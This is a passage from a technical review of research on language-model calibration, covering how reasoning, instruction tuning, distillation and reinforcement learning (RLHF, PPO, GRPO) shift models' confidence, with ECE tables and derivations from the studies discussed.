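To find out which parts of the reasoning help, Yoon and colleagues edited the Qwen2.5 reasoning model's text and asked for its confidence again. Deleting the part where the model assessed its own confidence raised ECE only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109, although AUROC improved. Removing the passages where the model considered alternatives or backtracked raised ECE the most, to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning. This last edit left only text that supported the final answer, which could make almost any judge overconfident. Still, the result suggests that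 reasoning helps by bringing up reasons to doubt the answer.

More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found that making the models continue after they had finished gave no reliable further gain. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse. Longer reasoning can uncover an error in a physics problem but can't supply a date the model never learned. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, their average confidence, which equals ECE when every answer is wrong, rose as effort increased, by 7 percentage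 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

Two other studies also found opposite results on whether longer reasoning improves calibration. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which used tasks with several correct solutions, longer reasoning was associated with lower and better-calibrated confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident when they let it reason for longer. But the model had to guess how much confidence climate scientists and cancer researchers had assigned to various statements, rather than judge its own answers.

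Mei and colleagues provide some of the more direct evidence on leading commercial models, though the four they tested came out between December 2024 and February 2025 and are now several generations old. All four tended to be overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Claude was the best calibrated overall. Mei and colleagues also gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and told it to look for flaws before rating the answer. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

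## What do instruction tuning and distillation do to calibration?

Instruction-tuned models are usually less well calibrated than their base models. This is puzzling because instruction tuning normally uses log loss, the same proper scoring rule that should calibrate a model during pretraining.

However, log loss rewards a model for calibration only on its training text. A model that memorizes a small training set can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, as the overfitted image classifiers did, which leaves it overconfident on new questions. Memorization is a smaller problem in pretraining because the text is vast and varied.

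### Six models before and after tuning

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, using the probabilities they assigned to the option letters. They tested the tuned versions with both the base model's plain prompt and a prompt in the chat template, which divides a conversation into user and assistant turns.

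| ECE on MMLU | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 0.131 and the chat template added 0.027, so the template explains only a small part of the increase. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template, so the models became more overconfident even as they became more accurate.

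These scores probably cover only the chosen answer, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe them as covering all four options. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B had a Brier score of 0.416, which is higher than an average over four options could be at its accuracy of 58%. If the scores do cover only the chosen answer, the model's ECE of 0.42 means that it was almost certain of nearly every answer, since it got 42% of them wrong.

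The tuned versions also did worse when the researchers asked for confidence explicitly. All six had higher ECE than their base versions, whether confidence was measured by P(True), a stated percentage or a stated phrase. But these results can't show that supervised training caused the increase, because most released instruct models have also had preference training or reinforcement learning. In the earlier Mistral comparison, the preference-trained version was the badly calibrated one.

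### Answers in the model's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models report higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They put each option of each MMLU question either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence that the option was correct. The table shows how much confidence and ECE rose when the option was in the assistant's turn.

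| Increase in the assistant's turn | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, six open models | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| ECE, six open models | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| Confidence, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |
| ECE, GPT-5.2 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.113 |

They call this ownership bias. If the models were mainly agreeing with the user, we would expect the opposite. The open models showed the same pattern on math problems, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options, although the effect was sometimes close to zero.

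A developer can reduce overconfidence, but not eliminate it, by moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking for the model's confidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the signal, they added up to an average of 198% to 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's message.

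The two prompts also differed in wording, for example "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not explain the whole effect. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence for every answer would have lowered ECE. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

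### Small, repeated and familiar training data

Researchers can isolate the effect of supervised tuning by doing the tuning themselves. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on two sets of instructions. An OpenAI model generated the first set, Alpaca, by expanding 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 examples. Volunteers wrote the second, OpenAssistant. The researchers used equally large samples of both and made three passes through them.

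Calibration generally got worse with each pass over the fine-tuning data, and it worsened more with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant. After one pass over OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but its ECE rose quickly after that. Training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, harmed calibration much less. These results all fit the memorization account. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to Alpaca's repetitiveness, which is plausible, but the datasets also differ in who wrote them and what they are about.

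Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows can also cause overconfidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted training questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then trained it on sets of equal size with different proportions of known and unknown facts. The more known facts a set contained, the worse the calibration, both on similar questions and on two other question sets. With only known facts, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps while confidence kept growing, whereas the two rose together with only unknown facts.

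A selection effect may explain part of this overconfidence. A model correctly answers nearly all questions about facts it already knows, so confidence close to 1 is right for those questions but too high for new ones that weren't selected this way. Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so their experiments concern later training for a specific task. Deleting known facts wasn't a reliable remedy, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one set of science questions and worsened it on another.

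A model can learn the right frequencies from supervised tuning even if it sees only one response to each prompt, as long as many similar prompts have different responses. Pretraining text also contains only one continuation of each passage. The single response harms calibration when the model sees it repeatedly, or when the training set leaves out other reasonable responses. So the common explanation, that supervised tuning concentrates the model's probability on one string by showing it a single confident response to each prompt, is incomplete.

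Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, propose a cause inside the model. They start from an earlier theorem, which in simplified form is

error on new data ≤ error on training data + d/σ + other terms.

Here d is the number of features the model uses to represent its input, and σ is small when some features nearly duplicate others. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which would lower σ and raise the limit on the error. A higher limit allows a larger error but doesn't imply one. Huang and colleagues argue from theory, rather than from measurements of the features, that this loss of diversity is the cause.

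### Label smoothing

Label smoothing makes extreme confidence costly during training. Normally the target probability is 1 for the next token in the training text and 0 for every other token. With a smoothing rate β and a vocabulary of K tokens, the target for token k becomes

(1 − β) × (1 if k is the actual next token, otherwise 0) + β/K.

With β = 0.1, the target for the actual token is just over 0.9, so the loss rises if the model gives it a higher probability than that. The smoothed loss is no longer a proper scoring rule for the original text. If a token really follows 70% of the time, the probability that minimizes the smoothed loss is about 0.63. Smoothing therefore offsets overconfidence with a bias toward underconfidence, and the two may not be the same size.

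Smoothing worked well in practice. Huang and colleagues trained three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing. The table shows the models' ECE on MMLU.

| Model, without → with smoothing | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

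ECE also fell in every case on two other question sets, while accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. Smoothing did little for Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues explain that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation, because it is small and has an even larger vocabulary but is extremely overconfident. They attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its token scores, although a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

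Wang and colleagues smoothed only the facts that the model already knew, which they identified during training by their low log loss. The average ECE of Llama 3 8B over five multiple-choice sets fell from 0.145 to 0.045, and accuracy did not drop on any set. Smoothing all the training data lowered accuracy in their tests, apparently because it interfered with learning new facts.

### When supervised tuning does little harm

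The unsmoothed results in the table also show that supervised tuning doesn't always ruin calibration. After training on OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.038, about as low as the best base models in the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. After training on Alpaca, its ECE was three times as high, which agrees with the results of Zhu and colleagues. But the choice of data made almost no difference to Gemma 2 2B's calibration, so data can't be the only factor.

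Results were also mixed for Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with supervised instruction tuning and no reinforcement learning. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared token confidence with the share of ten samples that matched the model's most likely answer. It used clear questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and more ambiguous ones from AmbigQA.

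| Question set and signal | PaLM ECE | Flan-PaLM ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, token confidence | 0.141 | 0.098 |
| Natural Questions, sampled agreement | 0.103 | 0.137 |
| AmbigQA, token confidence | 0.316 | 0.356 |
| AmbigQA, sampled agreement | 0.120 | 0.137 |

Cole and colleagues conclude that tuning worsened the calibration of token confidence, but its calibration improved on the clear questions. Sampled agreement became slightly less well calibrated on both the clear and the ambiguous questions, though it remained far better calibrated than token confidence on the ambiguous ones. Accuracy rose by 13 to 14 percentage points, so some of the changes in ECE may come from better answers rather than different confidence.

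*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that supervised tuning made confidence measures worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. The cases covered 12 measures, six models and three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and math). The study measured how well confidence ranked answers by quality, as AUROC does, not whether it matched accuracy.

The even split may also be an artefact of treating high token entropy as high confidence, when high entropy means a model is unsure. That mistake would explain why average token probability and average token entropy changed by almost equal and opposite amounts throughout. For one model on reading comprehension, the changes were +0.626 and −0.638. For token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in math.

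### What a student inherits from its teacher

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If they can access the teacher's token probabilities, they can use them as training targets. Suppose the teacher gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. The student then learns the probability of each city, not just which one is most likely. Developers often raise the temperature during training, which flattens both models' probabilities and gives the less likely options more weight. At a temperature of 2, the targets become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, but a student that matches them perfectly still gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at the normal temperature of 1.

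Developers often have only the teacher's text, for example because the teacher's owner sells access without revealing the probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the target is then 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token, so distillation becomes ordinary supervised tuning on the teacher's replies. The student could still learn that the teacher answers "Canberra" 60% of the time if it sees enough samples per question, but much of that information is lost when the data has one reply per question or only replies that passed a check.

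Zhu and colleagues' Alpaca models learned from text written by a teacher model, and their token confidence became less well calibrated. By contrast, the Qwen2.5 model described in the last section, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, had better-calibrated stated confidence than the ordinary chat version. These results involve different kinds of confidence and different comparisons, so they don't establish a general effect of learning from text.

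Access to the teacher's probabilities doesn't guarantee calibration either. The distillation loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's confidence, even if that confidence doesn't match the teacher's accuracy. A small student may also fail to match the teacher closely, so *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that distillation can pass on accuracy without calibration.

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured the effect of distillation on calibration using multiple-choice questions. The teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of only 44.7%. A student trained on its probabilities had a confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the answer from the teacher's activations, and it had a confidence of 52% and an accuracy of 50.3%. A student trained on the probe's probabilities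 had a confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%, so most of the first student's overconfidence had come from its training targets.

Other work also suggests that better-calibrated teachers produce better-calibrated students. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that such students had lower ECE on data that differed from their training data. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the teachers estimated their uncertainty by combining many predictions. Their students gave comparable estimates from a single prediction, though only in text classification.

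A different problem arises when the teacher has information that the student will not have. In one form of self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher is also given a worked solution. A teacher given the answer "Canberra" can reasonably state a confidence of 100%. A student that copies that confidence is overconfident if it would get the question right only 60% of the time on its own.

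Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested two such methods on two models and two kinds of task. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. According to their figures, accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in every case, although they conclude that it widened. On science questions, for example, one method raised the confidence of Qwen3-8B from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%.

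The student's confidence could still become less informative. On tasks that required software tools, the same method raised its average confidence to 99.6%. The chance that a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because nearly all answers now tied in confidence. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence in the training examples with the share of the student's own attempts that were correct. The chance that a correct answer had the higher confidence rose to 0.555, and ECE fell from 0.321 to 0.228, while accuracy rose slightly.

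## Does reinforcement learning make models overconfident?

Reinforcement learning often makes models more confident, but its effect on calibration depends on the reward, the algorithm and the confidence signal. The best-known evidence that it harms calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the lettered options on a subset of MMLU, ECE rose from an almost perfect 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training.

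An error of 0.074 is large for this measure, because it is averaged over all four options, and most of those are wrong options with low probabilities. A model that put all its probability on one option every time and was right on 86.4% of questions, GPT-4's score on MMLU as a whole, would have an ECE of only 0.068, because a quarter of its probabilities would be too high by 0.136 and the rest too low by 0.045.

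Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the change, since OpenAI found that the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The second diagram is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But GPT-4's post-training may have included other stages, and OpenAI published no diagram for a post-trained version without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the two diagrams how much of the loss of calibration came from reinforcement learning.

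### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and answer A is right on 60% of them and answer B on 40%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model answers A with probability π, its expected reward is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π,

which is highest at π = 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) similarly notes that such rewards encourage models to guess when they are uncertain.

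In RLHF, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this effect. If π₀ is the starting model, r(y) the expected reward for answer y and β the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

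π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the starting model tilted by the exponentiated reward. For two answers, the odds are

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

If a calibrated starting model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, and their expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4, then β = 0.1 gives odds for A of 1.5 × e² ≈ 11. The probability of A rises to 0.92, which is 0.32 above its accuracy.

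| β | Probability of answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 |

Without the penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer a probability of 1, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states. The effect of β, the penalty's weight, depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate this effect for rewards learned from human choices. The usual assumption is that the difference in reward between two responses equals the log odds that a person prefers the first. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, odds of 4 to 1, and the starting model gives both the same probability. At β = 1, the trained model would reproduce the 80/20 split. At β = 0.1,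 training raises the odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use β values between 0.01 and 0.1, and they expect token confidence to be poorly calibrated as a result.

This derivation describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before it. Sharpening also doesn't necessarily change which answers have higher confidence than others, so adjusting the temperature afterwards can restore some of the lost calibration.

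Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often has no KL penalty at all. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On competition problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (The paper defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities. That would be close to zero for a long solution, so these values probably come from some other measure.)

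Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that, without a term rewarding variety, every optimal model gives all its probability to a single output. This claim is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions gets the same reward. It also wouldn't establish overconfidence, since a confidence of 1 would be accurate for a model whose outputs were always correct. Overconfidence arises on questions the model can't answer reliably, as in the 60/40 example.

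### Reward models that favor stated confidence

RLHF can sharpen token probabilities, and it can also affect stated confidence, because the reward model scores the whole response, including any claim about how sure the model is. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took about 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of reward models in which one response in each pair is known to be better. They added a line stating either high confidence (a random number from 7 to 10, out of 10) or low confidence (from 0 to 3), and checked which response scored higher in several combinations.

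| How often this response scored higher | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one, with no confidence stated | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| The better one with high confidence, against itself with low | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| The worse one with high confidence, against itself with low | 87% | 94% | 38% |
| The worse one with high confidence, against the better one with low | 59% | 52% | 31% |

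The two ordinary reward models, ArmoRM and one based on Llama 3, nearly always gave the more confident version of a response the higher score, even when it was the worse response in its pair. When neither response stated a confidence level, ArmoRM scored the worse one higher in 8% of pairs and the Llama 3 model did so in 17%. Both figures rose to more than half when the worse response stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence. A Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, which also works as a reward model, favored high confidence in only about 60% of cases.

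Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on responses with a stated confidence attached, so that a better response scores higher with high confidence and a worse one with low confidence. The retrained reward model (last column of the table) no longer gave bad responses higher scores for high confidence, and it was almost as good as before at picking the better response when neither included a confidence level.

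The second remedy, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model but removes the confidence line before scoring. If r̂ is the resulting score, Δ a running average of past scores and s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 gets a final reward of 1.9 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. For a response that scores 0.5, the rewards at those two confidences are 0.1 and 0.9, so stating low confidence earns a higher reward. But because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, the best choice is always 1 if the model expects to beat the average and 0 if it expects to fall short. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule. The score r̂ also measures how much people would like the response, not whether it is correct.

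Leng and colleagues trained two models in each way and tested them on six question sets, with and without written reasoning. The table shows each model's average across the twelve results.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: ECE | AUROC | Mistral 7B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 0.387 | 0.560 | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.373 | 0.545 |
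| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.324 | 0.568 |

The paper concludes that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but ECE fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons with the supervised models, mostly because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, PPO raised confidence in all 24 comparisons, but the average increase was only about 1 percentage point, while accuracy rose by an average of nearly 3.

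The third row is better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. In ordinary PPO, none of the training prompts included requests for confidence, so the reward model had few confidence statements to score. When Leng and colleagues added these requests and kept the biased reward model, Llama 3 became much worse, while Mistral changed much less. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 stated nearly the same high confidence for every answer, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six question sets.

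Both remedies lowered ECE and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary PPO. However, AUROC barely changed, so they mainly lowered the models' confidence and did little to make it better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. An average ECE of around 0.3 is still very high.

### The answer token after a chain of reasoning

Automatic checks of correctness avoid the biases of a reward model, but a different problem arises when the model reasons before it answers. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the final answer token in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Before doing any training of their own, they sampled 64 reasoned responses to each question. In between 95% and almost 100% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the model gave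 its answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

They suspected that the token merely copies the conclusion of the reasoning. To test this, they replaced the reasoning on one question with reasoning from another that had led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, still with almost complete confidence.

The probability of an answer A to a question x depends on every chain of reasoning z that the model might write:

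P(A | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(A | x, z).

If six chains of thought in ten conclude that Australia's capital is Canberra and the other four conclude that it is Sydney, the model's probability of answering Canberra is about 0.6. Yet the answer token has a probability near 1 in every response, because the model has already written its conclusion by then. Most of the uncertainty is in which chain the model generates, so a researcher who looks only at the answer token's probability misses it. Sampling many responses and counting how often they answer Canberra would recover the 0.6.

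Yaldiz and colleagues then compared supervised tuning with GRPO. They trained each model on 500 examples of one task, either answering commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) or deciding whether a prompt is safe (OpenAI Moderation), and also tested it on a similar dataset it had not trained on. The table shows ECE, averaged over the three models.

| Question set | Before training | Supervised tuning | GRPO | GRPO with an extra loss |
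|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.030 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 | 0.076 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 | 0.103 |

The paper describes reinforcement learning as producing extremely overconfident models, but ECE was lower after GRPO than before it for every model and question set. The models were already nearly certain of everything, and they stayed that way while their accuracy improved. GRPO failed to remove the overconfidence, which is different from causing it. (These Qwen3 models had also been through post-training already, so they were not base models.)

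The comparison with supervised tuning also mixes the effect of the training method with that of the response format. The supervised models learned to give the answer immediately, so their answer token had to reflect their uncertainty about the question, whereas the GRPO models reasoned first. The difference in calibration may therefore come largely from the format, and Yaldiz and colleagues did not test supervised models that reason. The supervised models were better calibrated but about 3 percentage points less accurate on average.

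Yaldiz and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO can't fix the problem because the model produces almost no responses with a less certain answer token for it to reinforce. Such responses wouldn't earn a higher reward anyway, since all correct answers earn the same reward whatever their probabilities. Their remedy, in the last column, adds a separate loss on the answer token. This loss pushes the token's probabilities toward an equal split among the options when the answer is wrong and toward certainty when it is right. ECE fell for all three models on all four sets, and accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO.

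### How GRPO favors extreme predictions

In one setting, a detail of GRPO does cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of events with random outcomes, such as whether reducing a gene's activity will strongly affect a cell. The reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for an event that happens 70% of the time is 0.7.

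They compared GRPO with PPO and with a simpler method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). All three reinforce a response according to its advantage, which is how much better its reward was than expected. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

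advantage of response i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

The division puts the rewards on a common scale, but it can also favor overconfident predictions. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model predicts 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36 for 0.7 and −0.11 for 0.9. If it doesn't, they are −1.20 and −2.30. The table shows the advantage of predicting 0.9.

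| Advantage of 0.9 | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the rare but large penalty outweighs the frequent small gain, so training favors 0.7. The division makes the gain and the penalty the same size, and since the event usually happens, training then favors 0.9. Once most predictions are at 0.9, training favors 0.99 for the same reason, and this continues until the model predicts the highest probability it can state.

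Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate version for any mix of predictions. If an event has probability p, the average advantage of a prediction is

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀,

where r₁ is its reward if the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. The terms with a 0 are the same quantities for when the event doesn't happen. As predictions gather above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

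Their experiments matched this account. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove every prediction to 0.01 or 0.99. They also trained Qwen3-4B on the results of real gene experiments:

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
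| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 0.5. The GRPO figure for the gene experiments may be worse than a careful developer would get. GRPO's reward on validation data started to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec used the same late checkpoint as for the other methods to see where its predictions ended up.

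This mechanism requires rewards that depend on a stated probability and an outcome that is random but the same for the whole group. Ordinary RLVR on math has neither. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division changes how much weight each question gets, but every correct response in a group still has the same advantage. The mechanism therefore can't explain the rising confidence that Ma and colleagues found.

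### More useful confidence after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make confidence more informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems. They used supervised tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions for one, GRPO with a correctness reward for another, and on-policy distillation for the third. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token.

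Li and colleagues' confidence score measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few tokens. It isn't a probability of being correct, so the study can't show whether any of the models is calibrated. It shows how useful the score is for judging a problem's difficulty before reasoning begins, abandoning unpromising solutions midway, and choosing among finished ones. For the last use, they compared a majority vote over all sampled solutions with a vote among the 10% with the highest average confidence.

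| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Only the model trained with reinforcement learning benefited clearly from the confidence filter. Its correct and incorrect solutions started with similar confidence, then diverged. In the distilled model, wrong solutions ended up with higher confidence than correct ones, so the filter kept the wrong ones. Supervised tuning gave the best signal for stopping early. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, dropping low-confidence solutions midway raised that model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% and cut token use to 30%.

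Before reasoning, the model trained with reinforcement learning has the lowest AUROC, 0.32, which means it was usually more confident on the problems it would fail than on those it would solve. Its confidence is still informative, because reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.68, higher than that of any other model in the table.

The gain from filtering is promising but uncertain. More than half of it comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and picking the single most confident solution did slightly worse than a majority vote. Li and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, and only on math. Still, their result fits the earlier ones. Training can raise confidence in every solution but raise it more in the correct ones, and a score that covers the whole solution can reflect uncertainty that the answer token's probability does not.

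Larger reasoning models also aren't always overconfident. As described earlier, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. Scale, a company that sells training data and tests AI models, prompted four of OpenAI's reasoning models for their confidence on easy math problems. Average stated confidence was 99% or 100% for three of them, but only 84% for o3, released in 2025, which got 96.7% of the problems right. All four had been through extensive reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't determine whether a model overstates or understates its confidence.

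### What to attribute to reinforcement learning itself

Reinforcement learning doesn't inherently make models overconfident, but it can remove an incentive for calibration. Log loss encourages a model to match its probabilities to actual frequencies. A model trained only on rewards loses that incentive unless the reward also encourages calibration. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated predictions of random events when the reward was a proper scoring rule, and developers can apply the same method to a model's confidence in its own answers.

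Sharpening comes mainly from a reward that counts only correctness or preference, combined with a weak or absent KL penalty. This combination is so common that it is reasonable to expect token confidence to be too high by default. The bias toward confident wording comes from the reward model, and retraining that model largely removed it. The drift to extreme predictions comes from one division in GRPO. Reasoning before answering makes the answer token nearly certain, and the Qwen3 models showed this near-certainty before GRPO began.

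For GPT-4, sharpening is the most likely of these explanations. OpenAI measured the probabilities of option letters, so a reward model's higher scores for confident wording would not have affected them directly. OpenAI also trained the model with PPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Testing this would require the model's rewards, its KL penalty and a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, none of which OpenAI has published.

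## Can models be trained to state calibrated confidence?

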